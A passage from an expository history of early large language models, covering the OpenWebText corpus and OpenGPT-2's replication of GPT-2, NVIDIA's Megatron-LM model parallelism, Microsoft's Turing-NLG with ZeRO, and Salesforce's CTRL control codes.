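| Text extraction | Dragnet and Newspaper | Newspaper |
| Blocklist of Reddit communities | yes | none described |
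| Removal of near-duplicates | rules not published | 5-gram similarity above 0.5 |
| Shortest document | 40 byte-pair tokens (in a published sample) | 128 tokens |
| Longest document | 1,024 byte-pair tokens (in a published sample) | no limit |

OpenAI published about 260,000 WebText documents after the Brown group had built its corpus. The group found that every document had between 40 and 1,024 byte-pair tokens, but it was too late to apply these limits to OpenWebText, which therefore lacks the short pages that WebText includes. The upper limit may have come from how OpenAI prepared the sample, since GPT-2's context is also 1,024 tokens long, but the lower one looks like a rule OpenAI used to clean WebText.

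*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a study of why language models produce abusive text, searched for near-duplicates and found that at least 2.3 million WebText documents, about 29%, also appear in OpenWebText. This overlap is low for two corpora built from the same site by nearly the same rules. According to the study, they cover different but overlapping periods. However, OpenWebText2's documentation says OpenWebText's coverage ends in December 2017, the same month as WebText's, so if both are right, their coverage must differ in the early years.

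Other causes probably contributed. Pages had changed or disappeared by the time the Brown group downloaded them, and the two groups may have kept different copies of the same story. Two extraction tools can also take different passages from the same page, and a search for similar text would then miss the match. The overlap in original pages may therefore be higher than 29%.

The same study scored each document with an automatic tool and counted it as toxic if it scored 0.5 or more. By this measure, 4.3% of WebText was toxic and 2.1% of OpenWebText. WebText's higher rate is surprising because OpenAI had used a blocklist to exclude sexually explicit and other offensive Reddit communities, while at least 212,000 OpenWebText documents, about 3%, came from links posted in communities that Reddit later banned or restricted. The study does not explain the gap. OpenWebText's longer minimum length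 might account for it, if short pages are more often abusive, but testing this would require the full WebText.

These percentages depend heavily on the measure. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) compared ten large corpora using a different classifier, which flagged 16.47% of OpenWebText's documents, the highest share of the ten. A second method in the same paper flagged 13.8%, but it flagged a higher share of two collections of academic papers, so it evidently catches much that is not abuse. Comparing WebText with OpenWebText is more informative than either percentage alone, because the same tool scored both.

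### Grover's code with GPT-2's objective

The Brown group adapted the training program that Zellers and colleagues had published with Grover. Grover's network already had GPT-2's design and vocabulary, so the main change was to drop Grover's separate fields, such as headline and date, and train the model on each page as ordinary running text, as OpenAI had done. The Brown code borrowed so much from Grover that a third-party code repository named opengpt-2, listed on Ecosyste.ms, still includes Grover's instructions and the form for requesting Grover-Mega.

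The group left Grover's hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate and batch size) almost unchanged. If the group also kept Grover-Mega's number of updates, OpenGPT-2 made about 50 passes through its corpus, which was a third the size of Grover's. The group estimated that the computing was worth about $50,000.

Leahy, like Gokaslan and Cohen at Brown, was new to language modelling, but he trained his model before the Grover team released its code. Gokaslan and Cohen started with Grover's settings, which had already trained a network of 1.5 billion parameters. They still had to build a corpus and run a large training job, and the code was not their only advantage, since they also worked with two professors. But anyone could now copy Grover's optimizer and learning-rate schedule, which had been the hardest gaps to fill in OpenAI's recipe.

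### "Similar perplexities over most datasets"

The Brown group reported that OpenGPT-2 had "similar perplexities over most datasets" to GPT-2, despite the differences in training text. If the claim is right, OpenGPT-2 reproduced GPT-2 far more closely than Leahy's model, whose perplexity on LAMBADA was more than twelve times GPT-2's.

The group had to guess at part of the testing procedure, which makes its claim of "similar" results less certain. It tried several times to ask OpenAI about the evaluation and details of the model but got no answers. Two months earlier, OpenAI had helped Leahy measure his model.

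The missing details could change the result by as much as a step in model size. On WikiText-103, the 1.5B GPT-2 beat the 774M version by 4.57 points, and OpenAI's fixes to the formatting of the test texts improved scores by about as much. A perfect copy of the largest GPT-2, tested without those fixes, could therefore score about the same as the 774M model tested with them and wrongly appear weaker than the original.

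Averaging the error over the model's own tokens, which outnumber the words, would instead lower the perplexity. At 1.2 tokens per word, for instance, a perplexity of 17.48 per word becomes 10.9 per token, which would make a mediocre copy of GPT-2 look excellent.

By August 2019, anyone could have checked for both problems by running OpenAI's smaller models through the same program, because OpenAI had published their weights and scores. If the program did not reproduce those scores, the fault would lie in the test, not the new model. Since November 2019, testers have also been able to run both 1.5B models side by side.

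*GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry*, an account of experiments in generating verse, describes OpenGPT-2's samples as good, "if perhaps not quite as good" as those of OpenAI's 1.5B model. This is one person's informal impression, but that person had long practice in using the models and no stake in either. It fits the OpenGPT-2 group's claim that the two models had close scores on most tests.

Published samples are weaker evidence because whoever posts them can choose the best. OpenAI's *Better language models* estimated that GPT-2 itself wrote reasonable text only about half the time on topics common in its training data, and that getting a good sample took a few tries.

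Radford and colleagues also tested GPT-2 on translation, summarisation, reading comprehension and factual questions, and two models with similar perplexities may not perform equally well on these tasks. Perplexity also does not measure whether readers would believe a fake article, which was the danger OpenAI had cited. Researchers at Cornell University tested this with GPT-2 and found that readers judged its articles genuine nearly as often as articles from the New York Times. OpenGPT-2 may well have been as convincing, but the Brown group's scores do not show whether it was.

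OpenGPT-2 had the same design and size as GPT-2 and was trained on a similar but far from identical corpus. Its scores were probably near GPT-2's on most tests of text prediction. No other outside model of that size in 2019 had a comparable claim to match GPT-2 on general text.

### Why the group published it

Gokaslan and Cohen gave two reasons for releasing the weights. The first was that withholding GPT-2 could protect the public only if it was hard to copy. They argued that since two master's students with no experience in language modelling had reproduced many of the paper's results, many other interested people could too. Solaiman and colleagues later wrote that the group had released its model partly to show that GPT-2 could be replicated.

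The second reason was that defenders needed such a model. The group relied on Grover's finding that a generator is the best detector of its own text. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen said that OpenAI's policy slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Chip Huyen, a deep-learning engineer at NVIDIA, told the magazine that a staged release had not been particularly useful here because the work was so easy to replicate, though she thought it might set a useful precedent.

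The first argument is strong against the idea that GPT-2 would stay out of the hands of a well-funded adversary, but weaker as a claim about everyone else. The pair had Grover's code, OpenAI's published vocabulary, free tools for collecting text, and computing worth about as much as a good salary. Leahy had most of this except Grover's code, and his model failed. These two attempts by newcomers, one successful, suggest that capable beginners could replicate GPT-2 if they had a working recipe and a large amount of computing. An ordinary spammer lacked the computing and probably the patience, and publishing the weights removed both obstacles. Such a user would still have needed suitable hardware, since the model could run on a desktop graphics card but was too large to train further on one at the time.

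The second argument is weaker for laboratories that could get Grover-Mega. By late August, researchers could download the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and apply for Grover-Mega, which had already proved good at detecting articles generated by the 1.5B GPT-2. OpenGPT-2 was more useful to people who wanted a general model, since Grover was mainly a news model, or who did not want to ask another team's permission.

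Both reasons concern GPT-2 in 2019. They do not address the concern that had persuaded Leahy, that publishing a copy teaches laboratories that delaying release is pointless. The Brown group's decision is also an example of the unilateralist's curse, because Leahy had chosen not to publish, but one other group's decision to do so was enough to make a 1.5B model public.

### What became of the corpus

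The group first released OpenWebText as a beta version. Gokaslan and Cohen acknowledged that it might need improvement because OpenAI had said so little about WebText, and they hoped it would encourage further attempts to reproduce GPT-2. They distributed it through Google Drive, and in May 2020 Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues (2020) deposited a 12.9 GB compressed copy, *OpenWebText*, in a research archive. Other catalogues later added the corpus, including the UCI Machine Learning Repository, as *Open Web Text Corpus* (2019). The group waived its rights in the packaging, but it did not own the pages and promised to remove material from the next version if an owner complained.

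Facebook's researchers used OpenWebText early on to train RoBERTa, an improved version of Google's BERT. Others used it for its original purpose, copying GPT-2. *Best Practices for Finetuning Large Transformer Language models* (2020) describes a copy of the smallest GPT-2 trained for about an eighth of OpenAI's presumed number of updates. The copy reached a perplexity of 21 on OpenWebText, compared with 17 for OpenAI's model, a difference of 0.21 nats per token. The test somewhat favoured OpenAI's model, which had trained on some of the same pages.

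The Brown group published its data but not complete working code for producing it. It had promised more, but OpenWebText2's documentation describes the original code as unavailable and points to several public programs that reproduce parts of the process. This was one reason for building OpenWebText2, whose makers released the source code for every stage. They also wanted newer pages and other languages, and they kept information about each page's Reddit post, which OpenWebText had left out. These omissions mattered less than they had for WebText, because anyone could inspect OpenWebText itself.

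The corpus became most popular long after its release. In April 2023, Brown University reported in *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* that OpenWebText had been the most downloaded of the 20,000 open datasets on Hugging Face from February into April. Downloads peaked at about 1.2 million in February and were still close to 500,000 a month in April. Gokaslan and Cohen suspected that the surge came from public interest in chatbots. Gokaslan said the corpus was "a de facto industry standard" because OpenAI had never released WebText.

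The download figures show that many programs fetched OpenWebText, but not how many people used it. A single automated job that downloads the corpus each time it starts can add hundreds of downloads. The figures are also little evidence of its use in the largest models of 2023, for which it was far too small. The counts and rates in *What's In My Big Data?* imply that OpenWebText holds about 7.8 billion tokens, while RedPajama, an open corpus from 2023, holds about a trillion, or 130 times as many.

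That small size suits experiments in which researchers train many small models and compare them on a standard text. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "openwebtext"* describes a single file of plain text with no labels, which makes the corpus easy to use. Gokaslan kept working with the corpus. *OpenWebText Corpus*, a catalogue entry by Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024), links it to their paper on a model that generates text by filling in hidden words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right.

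By 2025 OpenWebText was no longer among the most popular corpora for training language models. AI World's *What are the most popular open datasets?* (2025) surveyed the fifty most-liked datasets on Hugging Face that June. For training language models from scratch, it named FineWeb, Dolma, RedPajama and Wikipedia. A separate index that first listed OpenWebText in 2025 gives it 72,481 Hugging Face downloads but does not state the period. If the figure is monthly, it is about a seventh of the April 2023 level.

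## Megatron-LM: training an 8.3-billion-parameter model, August 2019 to March 2020

On 13 August 2019, shortly before the Brown group released OpenGPT-2, NVIDIA announced a language model with GPT-2's design and 8.3 billion parameters. NVIDIA makes the graphics processors (GPUs) that many laboratories use to train neural networks, and it trained the model on its own supercomputer, the DGX SuperPOD. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia claims new breakthroughs in real-time conversational AI* (2019), Bryan Catanzaro, who led NVIDIA's applied deep-learning research, told reporters that the industry was moving toward much larger language models.

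Leahy and the Grover team had made 1.5 billion parameters fit in memory by replacing Adam with an optimizer that stores less. That was not enough for 8.3 billion, so NVIDIA's researchers split the model across several processors. They published the code and described the method in *Megatron-LM*, first posted on 17 September 2019 and last revised in March 2020.

### Why the model could not fit on one processor

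Training with Adam takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 8.3 billion parameters needs about 133 GB of memory, not counting each layer's intermediate results. NVIDIA used its V100 processors, which have 32 GB each, so it would need at least five to hold the 133 GB.

An optimizer that used less memory would not have made the model fit on one V100. Even at 16 bits per number, the weights take 16.6 GB and their gradients another 16.6 GB, which together exceed the GPU's memory. NVIDIA's *MegatronLM*, a research post that accompanied the work, reported that a model with 1.2 billion parameters fitted on one V100. That model needs about 19 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, and intermediate results use much of the GPU's remaining memory.

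### Three ways to divide the work

The simplest way to train on many processors is data parallelism. Each processor holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the batch. The processors then average their gradients so every copy makes the same update. They do this with an all-reduce, an operation that sums the gradients across processors, element by element, and gives every processor the total.

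In the August announcement, NVIDIA also reported training BERT-Large, Google's 340-million-parameter model, in 47 minutes on 1,472 V100s. BERT-Large fits on a single V100, so data parallelism was sufficient. Data parallelism requires every processor to hold all the parameters, so it can't be used alone to train a model that is too big for one processor.

Model parallelism divides one copy of the model among several processors, either between layers or within them. Google's GPipe, an example of pipeline parallelism, gives each processor a group of consecutive layers. In a 72-layer model split among eight processors, each would hold nine layers. The second processor has nothing to do until the first has finished. GPipe reduces this idle time by cutting the batch into pieces and sending them through one after another. If eight sequences pass through eight processors one at a time, the forward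 pass takes 15 steps and each processor works during 8 of them. Using more pieces reduces the idle time further.

Intra-layer parallelism splits every layer across the processors, which all work on the same tokens at once. No processor waits for another to finish an earlier layer, but they have to exchange results inside every layer. Google's Mesh-TensorFlow already worked this way. NVIDIA's team thought existing tools were hard to use because they relied on special compilers, scaled badly or required a different optimizer. It built its own version by adding a few communication steps to an ordinary transformer program written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

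### Splitting the feed-forward network

The feed-forward network is the simpler part of a transformer layer to divide. It multiplies each token's vector x by a table of numbers, A, which lengthens the vector. It then applies an activation function to each number in the vector separately and multiplies the result by a second table, B, which shortens the vector. Without the activation function, a single multiplication could replace both.

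NVIDIA split A by columns and B by rows. A small example with two processors shows why this works. Let x be (1, 2), and let A have the rows (1, 0, 2, −1) and (1, −1, 0, 1). Let B have the rows (1, 0), (2, 1), (0, 1) and (1, −1). The activation in this example replaces negative numbers with zero. GPT-2 uses a smoother function, but the same argument applies.

On a single processor, x times A is (3, −2, 2, 1). The activation turns this into (3, 0, 2, 1), and multiplying by B gives (4, 1). With two processors, the first holds the first two columns of A and the first two rows of B, and the second holds the rest:

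| Step | Processor 1 | Processor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply x by its columns of A | (3, −2) | (2, 1) |
| Apply the activation | (3, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Multiply by its rows of B | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Add the two results (all-reduce) | (4, 1) | (4, 1) |

Both processors have the correct answer after one exchange. Neither needs the other's numbers before the last step, because each column of A produces one number of the longer vector and the activation function acts on each number separately.

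Splitting A by rows would have required another exchange. Processor 1 would hold the first row and the first number of x, giving (1, 0, 2, −1). Processor 2 would hold the second row and the second number, giving (2, −2, 0, 2). The activation should be applied to the total of these partial sums, (3, −2, 2, 1), which gives (3, 0, 2, 1). If each processor applied the activation to its own partial sum first, the results would be (1, 0, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 0, 2), which add up to (3, 0, 2, 2). The final answer would then be (5, 0), which is wrong. The processors would therefore have to add their partial sums before the activation, when the vector is four times its normal length.

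Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates the gradients by working from the prediction error back towards the first layer. This requires one more all-reduce. Suppose the error rises by 1 for each unit increase in the first output number and does not depend on the second. From its own slices, processor 1 calculates that the error changes by (1, 1) per unit change in the two numbers of x, and processor 2 calculates (−1, 1). Both slices received the whole of x, so the true gradient is the sum, (0, 2). The all-reduce computes this sum, which the layer below needs.

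Processors in the group don't need to exchange gradients for A and B. Each processor calculates the gradients for its own slice and keeps Adam's running averages only for that slice, so all 16 bytes per parameter are divided along with the weights.

### Attention and vocabulary

GPT-2 splits self-attention among several heads. For every token, each head uses three matrices to make a query, a key and a value. It then mixes the values using weights computed from the queries and keys. An output matrix combines the results of all the heads.

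NVIDIA gave each processor whole attention heads, because the heads do not interact until the output table. It split the query, key and value tables by columns, which kept each head's calculation on one processor, and split the output table by rows. NVIDIA split the feed-forward network the same way, and each needs one all-reduce in the forward pass and one in the backward pass. NVIDIA's 8.3B model had 24 heads, so each of eight processors handled three.

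Each layer therefore needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, or 288 per update for 72 layers. With eight sequences of 1,024 tokens and a width of 3,072, each all-reduce combines about 50 MB of 16-bit numbers, for a total of 14.5 GB per update. NVIDIA gave the bandwidth between processors as 300 GB per second inside a server and 100 GB per second between servers, which favoured keeping the eight slices of a model in the same server.

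The team also divided the table of token vectors among the eight processors by vocabulary. GPT-2's 50,257 tokens do not divide evenly by eight, and the processors multiply tables most efficiently when their dimensions are multiples of 128. NVIDIA therefore padded the vocabulary to 51,200 entries, the next multiple of 8 × 128, so each processor held 6,400.

The same table produces the scores for the next token at the end of the network. Collecting all 51,200 scores for every position on one processor would have required a lot of communication between processors. NVIDIA avoided this by combining the output step with the calculation of the prediction error. The probability of the correct token depends only on its own score and one total over the vocabulary, so each processor can add up its part of that total and share the subtotal.

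### Speed on 512 processors

NVIDIA tested the method by enlarging the model as it added processors, keeping about a billion parameters on each. It then combined model parallelism with data parallelism by running 64 copies of each model. The memory figures in the table include 16 bytes per parameter and exclude intermediate results.

| Parameters | Layers | Width | GPUs per copy | GPUs for 64 copies | Memory per GPU |
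|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 40 | 1,536 | 1 | 64 | 19 GB |
| 2.5 billion | 54 | 1,920 | 2 | 128 | 20 GB |
| 4.2 billion | 64 | 2,304 | 4 | 256 | 17 GB |
| 8.3 billion | 72 | 3,072 | 8 | 512 | 17 GB |

Speed is measured in FLOPS, the number of arithmetic operations per second on numbers with a fractional part. The 1.2B model on a single V100 ran at 39 teraFLOPS (39 trillion operations a second), which was 30% of the chip's theoretical peak. Eight V100s sharing one copy of the 8.3B model reached 77% of eight times that speed. Communication between the chips accounts for part of the loss, and the team found that using more attention heads also slowed the model slightly.

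NVIDIA reports an efficiency of 76% for all 512 processors alongside its headline speed of 15.1 petaFLOPS (15,100 trillion operations a second), but 74% in its detailed scaling results. The 76% matches the headline speed, since 512 processors at 39 teraFLOPS each would reach 20.0 petaFLOPS. An efficiency of 74% would mean about 14.8 petaFLOPS. The difference is small, and NVIDIA gives the headline speed as "up to" 15.1 petaFLOPS, so it may be the best measurement rather than a typical one.

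The single-processor baseline matters more, because a slow baseline makes any efficiency figure look better. NVIDIA's *MegatronLM's Supercharged V1.0* reported that software improvements had raised the speed of the 1.2B model to 62.4 teraFLOPS, 60% above the published figure. The method had scaled well in 2019, but the program had left much of each chip's speed unused.

### The first run had too little text

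NVIDIA's August announcement described a different training run from the one in the paper. Exxact, a company that sells computers with NVIDIA's chips, described some of the steps in the August run in a blog post, *Megatron Unleashed* (2019). The researchers used the public OpenWebText scraping code to gather pages linked on Reddit. They removed Wikipedia, non-English text and near-duplicates, leaving 8.1 million web addresses and 37 GB of text, slightly less than WebText. They trained models with 345 million, 775 million, 2.5 billion and 8.3 billion parameters on this text.

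After about six passes through the text, the largest model began to overfit, improving on its training text while getting worse on text it had not trained on. The team stopped the run early. The model's best perplexity on WikiText-103 was 17.41, practically the same as the 17.48 of OpenAI's 1.5B model, which had less than a fifth as many parameters.

The corpus was probably too small for the model. At about 4.8 bytes per token, the rate implied by NVIDIA's later figures, 37 GB would hold about 7.7 billion tokens, fewer than the model's 8.3 billion parameters. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem and suggested using larger datasets.

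The announcement presented its perplexity of 17.41 as an improvement on the previous record of 18.3, set by Transformer-XL. Three weeks later, NVIDIA's research post credited a paper by Krause and colleagues with 16.43, so by that standard the first 8.3B model did not hold the record. The August result is good evidence that NVIDIA could train a model of this size, but almost no evidence that doing so was worthwhile. On its own, it would have suggested that GPT-2's approach had little room left for improvement.

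### The second run, on 174 GB

On 5 September 2019, NVIDIA updated its post with results from a new run on 174 GB of text, more than four times as much as WebText. The corpus combined Wikipedia, OpenWebText, the RealNews articles that the Grover team had collected, and CC-Stories, a selection of story-like pages from Common Crawl. University groups had released OpenWebText and RealNews only months earlier, as part of efforts to copy or adapt GPT-2.

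The researchers dropped documents shorter than 128 tokens and removed near-duplicates with locality-sensitive hashing, as the Brown group had done, using a similarity threshold of 0.7. About 40 million documents remained. They left out a large collection of books because it overlaps with the sources of LAMBADA's passages.

Unlike OpenAI, NVIDIA published its training settings. The learning rate rose to 0.00015 over the first 3,000 updates and then fell along a cosine curve to 0.00001. NVIDIA used the Adam optimizer and a dropout of 0.1. These values may have differed from OpenAI's, but they were known to work at several model sizes.

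*Megatron-LM* gives enough detail to work out the length of the run and the computing it used:

1. The model trained for 300,000 updates, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. That is 157 billion tokens.
2. One pass through the corpus took 68,507 updates, so the run made 300,000 ÷ 68,507, or about 4.4, passes.
3. Each pass took 2.10 days on 512 processors, so the whole run took about 9.2 days.
4. Multiplying 9.2 days by 24 hours and 512 processors gives about 113,000 GPU-hours, worth several hundred thousand dollars at the cloud prices of the time.

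The measured speed of 15.1 petaFLOPS provides a check on the 9.2 days of training derived from the time per pass. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For 8.3 billion parameters and 157 billion tokens, that is 7.8 × 10²¹ operations. At the measured speed, this would take 6.0 days, about a third less than the first estimate.

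Recomputation probably explains most of the difference. To save memory, NVIDIA's program discarded most of the intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculated them during the backward pass. This adds about two operations per parameter per token, for a total of eight, and brings the estimate to 8.0 days. The attention calculation, which the rule of thumb leaves out, adds a few percent. Since 15.1 petaFLOPS was also a maximum, 9.2 days is plausible for the real run. The 9.2 days exclude failed attempts, trial runs and the smaller models, so NVIDIA must have used more than 113,000 GPU-hours on the project.

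### How the scores compare with GPT-2's

The March 2020 version of the paper gives results for models of three sizes, each trained for 300,000 updates. The table shows them alongside the scores OpenAI reported for GPT-2.

| Model | Parameters | WikiText-103 perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 26.37 | 55.48% |
| NVIDIA | 355 million | 19.31 | 45.18% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 17.48 | 63.24% |
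| NVIDIA | 2.5 billion | 12.76 | 61.73% |
| NVIDIA | 8.3 billion | 10.81 | 66.51% |

The 8.3B model beat GPT-2 on both WikiText-103 and LAMBADA. The 2.5B model, which had 60% more parameters than GPT-2, did much better than it on WikiText-103 but worse on LAMBADA. Taken at face value, the LAMBADA result would mean that NVIDIA had trained its models less well than OpenAI.

Different scoring explains the LAMBADA result. OpenAI's 63.24% for the 1.5B GPT-2 depends on a filter for very common words, which NVIDIA did not use. Without the filter, that model scores 52.66%, about 9 points below NVIDIA's 2.5B model and about 14 points below its 8.3B model. The 355M models fit the same explanation, since NVIDIA's scores 10.3 points below OpenAI's, close to the 10.6 points that the filter added to the largest GPT-2's score.

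NVIDIA's scoring was also strict when the last word of a passage consisted of several tokens. NVIDIA counted an answer as correct only if the model predicted all of them, although the program gave the model the correct earlier tokens when scoring each later one.

#### WikiText-103 and the effect of Wikipedia

NVIDIA's lead on WikiText-103, which is drawn from Wikipedia, is harder to interpret because its models had trained on the same kind of text. OpenAI had removed Wikipedia from its corpus, while NVIDIA left out only the articles in the test.

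NVIDIA's 355-million-parameter model has a perplexity of 19.31, while OpenAI's model of the same size has 26.37, a difference of 0.31 nats per word. The 8.3B model leads the 1.5B GPT-2 by 0.48 nats, so a large part of that lead may come from the training text and test procedure rather than size. The August run also suggests that the training text matters. Its 8.3B model, trained on a smaller corpus without Wikipedia, scored 17.41, and the new corpus lowered this to 10.81.

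NVIDIA's series of models is better evidence for the value of larger models than any comparison with GPT-2, because the training corpus stayed the same. As the models grew from 355 million to 8.3 billion parameters, perplexity fell from 19.31 to 10.81, a 0.58-nat reduction in loss, and LAMBADA accuracy rose by 21 points.

#### Adjusting the perplexity

Like OpenAI, NVIDIA repaired the formatting of the test text and averaged the error over its 245,566 words instead of its 270,329 tokens. The 8.3B model had a perplexity of 10.81, whose natural logarithm, 2.38, is the error per word. Averaging over tokens would have given an error of 2.16 and a perplexity of 8.7.

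The model can process only 1,024 tokens at once. To score a longer text, NVIDIA moved this window forward 32 tokens at a time, so nearly every token had a long passage before it. Cutting the text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens would take far less computing, but the first few tokens of each block would have almost no context. NVIDIA described this method in its post and put the evaluation code in its repository.

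#### Overlap between training and test text

Like OpenAI, NVIDIA checked for memorised test material by counting eight-token sequences shared by the test and training sets. *Megatron-LM* reports an overlap of at most 10.8% for WikiText-103 and 1.4% for LAMBADA.

NVIDIA considered the 10.8% overlap acceptable because WikiText-103's own training articles have a 9.09% overlap with the test set. The comparison is reasonable, since encyclopedia articles share stock phrases and facts. However, OpenAI's figure for WebText was 2.42%, so over four times as much of the test's wording appeared in NVIDIA's training data as in GPT-2's. The model's LAMBADA result is more trustworthy than its WikiText-103 result because the overlap with LAMBADA was low.

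### What NVIDIA changed and what it kept to itself

The first version of the paper, posted twelve days after the September update, reported the same perplexity of 10.8 and accuracy of 66.5% for the 8.3B model. By March 2020 the researchers had added a 3.9-billion-parameter model based on BERT and slightly revised the scores of the smaller GPT-2 models. Slides by Raul Puri, a member of the team, give the older scores. In *Megatron-LM*, Puri (2020) listed a perplexity of 19.22 and an accuracy of 46.26% for the 355M model, and 12.68 and 61.52% for the 2.5B model. The revisions did not change the order of the models.

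| | August 2019 announcement | March 2020 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 37 GB, pages linked on Reddit | 174 GB, four sources including Wikipedia |
| Near-duplicate threshold | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| End of the 8.3B run | stopped early after overfitting | completed 300,000 updates |
| WikiText-103 perplexity, 8.3B | 17.41 | 10.81 |

The August announcement is still online, so readers can easily mistake its 17.41 for the final result. An early version of the repository's instructions, preserved in *Megatron LM*, a copy on GitHub, adds to the confusion. It includes the claim that larger models could pass the 1.5B GPT-2's WikiText score in as few as five passes through the training text, but does not identify the corpus the team used.

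NVIDIA appears never to have published the weights of the 8.3B model. Its announcement, research post and paper offer the code, and the team wrote that it was sharing the work "so that the community may reproduce our efforts and extend them". The trained GPT-2-style model later available from the repository had 345 million parameters. Without the 8.3B model's weights, nobody outside the company could test its scores directly or find out how convincing its text was.

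NVIDIA released the training code but not the weights, nearly the reverse of what OpenAI had done with GPT-2, when it published the weights of its smaller models and kept back the training code. Neither NVIDIA's announcement nor its research post discusses misuse, so neither suggests that it withheld the weights out of caution. The company gained from spreading the code, since anyone who used it at full scale would need hundreds of GPUs, which NVIDIA sells.

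The code gave replicators a tested method and working settings for training models several times larger than GPT-2, which the weights would not have provided. But it did not help the kind of outsider who had copied GPT-2 with borrowed computing, because the 8.3B run had needed 32 servers with 16 V100s each for more than a week.

### Microsoft's Turing-NLG

Microsoft's *Turing-NLG* (2020) announced the first larger successor, a 17-billion-parameter model, on 10 February. The model has 78 layers and a width of 4,256, and it follows the same basic design as Megatron-LM. Microsoft used NVIDIA's code to split it across GPUs. It trained the model on the same type of data and, to make the results comparable, repeated NVIDIA's schedule of 300,000 updates, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

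At 16 bytes per parameter, 17 billion parameters need 272 GB. Split across four V100s, that is 68 GB each, more than twice what each can hold. With NVIDIA's method alone, Microsoft would have needed 16 processors for each copy of the model. NVIDIA's team had warned in the paper that models beyond 16 billion parameters would not fit on the 16 processors of one server. Splitting a model across servers would have sent the frequent data exchanges within each layer over the slower links between servers.

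Microsoft reduced the number of processors per copy of the model to four with ZeRO, a method for removing duplicate storage. In ordinary data parallelism, every copy stores the same running averages for the Adam optimizer. ZeRO divides this data among the copies, and the processors exchange the updated weights after each step. Microsoft's *ZeRO & DeepSpeed* presents ZeRO as part of DeepSpeed, a free software library released along with the model.

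By a rough estimate, this is enough. Each of the four processors holds a quarter of the model, or 4.25 billion parameters. At 16 bits, the weights and gradients take 4 bytes per parameter, or 17 GB. The other 12 bytes hold Adam's averages and a full-precision copy of the weights, which would add 51 GB. Dividing that among 64 copies of the model reduces it to 0.8 GB per processor, for a total of about 18 GB.

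Microsoft reported that it could train the model with 256 V100s, where NVIDIA's code alone would have needed 1,024. This fourfold saving is consistent with using 4 processors per copy of the model instead of 16, with the number of copies staying at 64. Microsoft also reported, based on its own measurements, that DeepSpeed cut training time by a factor of three.

The scores improved modestly. According to *bigger is better*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model had a perplexity of 10.21 on WikiText-103, against 10.81 for NVIDIA's, and an accuracy of 67.98% on LAMBADA, against 66.51%. Doubling the number of parameters had lowered the error by 0.06 nats per word, while NVIDIA's slightly more than threefold increase, from 2.5 to 8.3 billion, had lowered it by 0.17.

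NVIDIA and Microsoft each trained their models on the same number of tokens regardless of size, which may have held back the larger ones. Turing-NLG was trained on about 9 tokens per parameter, and NVIDIA's 8.3B model on 19. NVIDIA's failed August run had already shown that a large model can have too little training text, but that model overfitted, a problem Microsoft did not report.

Microsoft did not release Turing-NLG to the public either. It offered a private demonstration to a small group of academics for testing and feedback, and said that the model could improve its Office programs. A year after OpenAI's announcement, outsiders could download the full GPT-2, several models of the same size, and the code behind two much larger models, but not those larger models.

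### Later uses of the code

NVIDIA later combined its method of splitting individual layers with pipeline parallelism, the approach it had passed over in 2019. Splitting layers works best among processors in the same server, so a pipeline can connect the servers, passing data only at the boundaries between groups of layers. NVIDIA estimated that 1,024 of its newer A100 processors could train a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters in just over a month. Each layer would be split eight ways and the layers divided into eight groups, so each copy of the model would use 64 processors and 16 copies would run in parallel. In tests with a trillion parameters, 3,072 A100s reached 502 petaFLOPS, 33 times the speed of the 2019 system.

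NVIDIA and Microsoft also combined their approaches. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes a model with 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. Its developers believed it was the largest model of its kind, excluding designs that use only part of the network for each token.

Two public Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, also used their own version of Megatron-LM to train Apertus, an open model with up to 70 billion parameters that they released in September 2025. A copy of the repository's instructions that Ecosyste.ms stored in July 2026 covers training for models in the style of GPT, BERT and Google's T5, with an example at GPT-3's scale. The instructions still include steps for measuring perplexity on WikiText and accuracy on LAMBADA, the two tests that NVIDIA had used to compare its models with GPT-2.

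## CTRL and OpenAI's release of the full model, September to November 2019

By the end of August 2019, anyone could download OpenGPT-2, but OpenAI had not released its 1.5B model. Over the next ten weeks, the business-software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model called CTRL, Google published a much larger one of a different kind, and OpenAI completed its staged release by publishing the 1.5B model on 5 November. Outsiders had already matched that model in size, and OpenAI had to explain what the delay had achieved.

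### CTRL and its control codes

GPT-2's users could steer it only by writing the opening of the text. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model that also takes a control code, a label such as "Wikipedia", "Horror" or "Reviews" placed before the text. The probability of a text x is still a product over its tokens, but each factor also depends on the code c: p(x | c) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, c).

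The team took the codes from the sources of the training text, so nobody had to label it by hand. Amazon product reviews got the reviews code, and users could add a star rating to get a positive or negative review. The team put each web page's address in front of its text, and CTRL learned how addresses relate to content. Given an invented CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister, it wrote about Bush and Blair when the address contained 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018. Grover's fields had offered similar control, but only over news.

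The codes also let the team estimate which source best explains a given passage. By Bayes' rule, p(c | x) is proportional to p(x | c) p(c), so if every source starts with equal weight, the best match is the code that makes the passage most probable. For "Global warming is a lie", the top match was a Reddit community that explains things in simple terms. Adding a full stop changed it to one for unpopular opinions. Because the results are this sensitive to punctuation, they are weak evidence of where a passage came from, and Keskar and colleagues warned that they do not measure truth.

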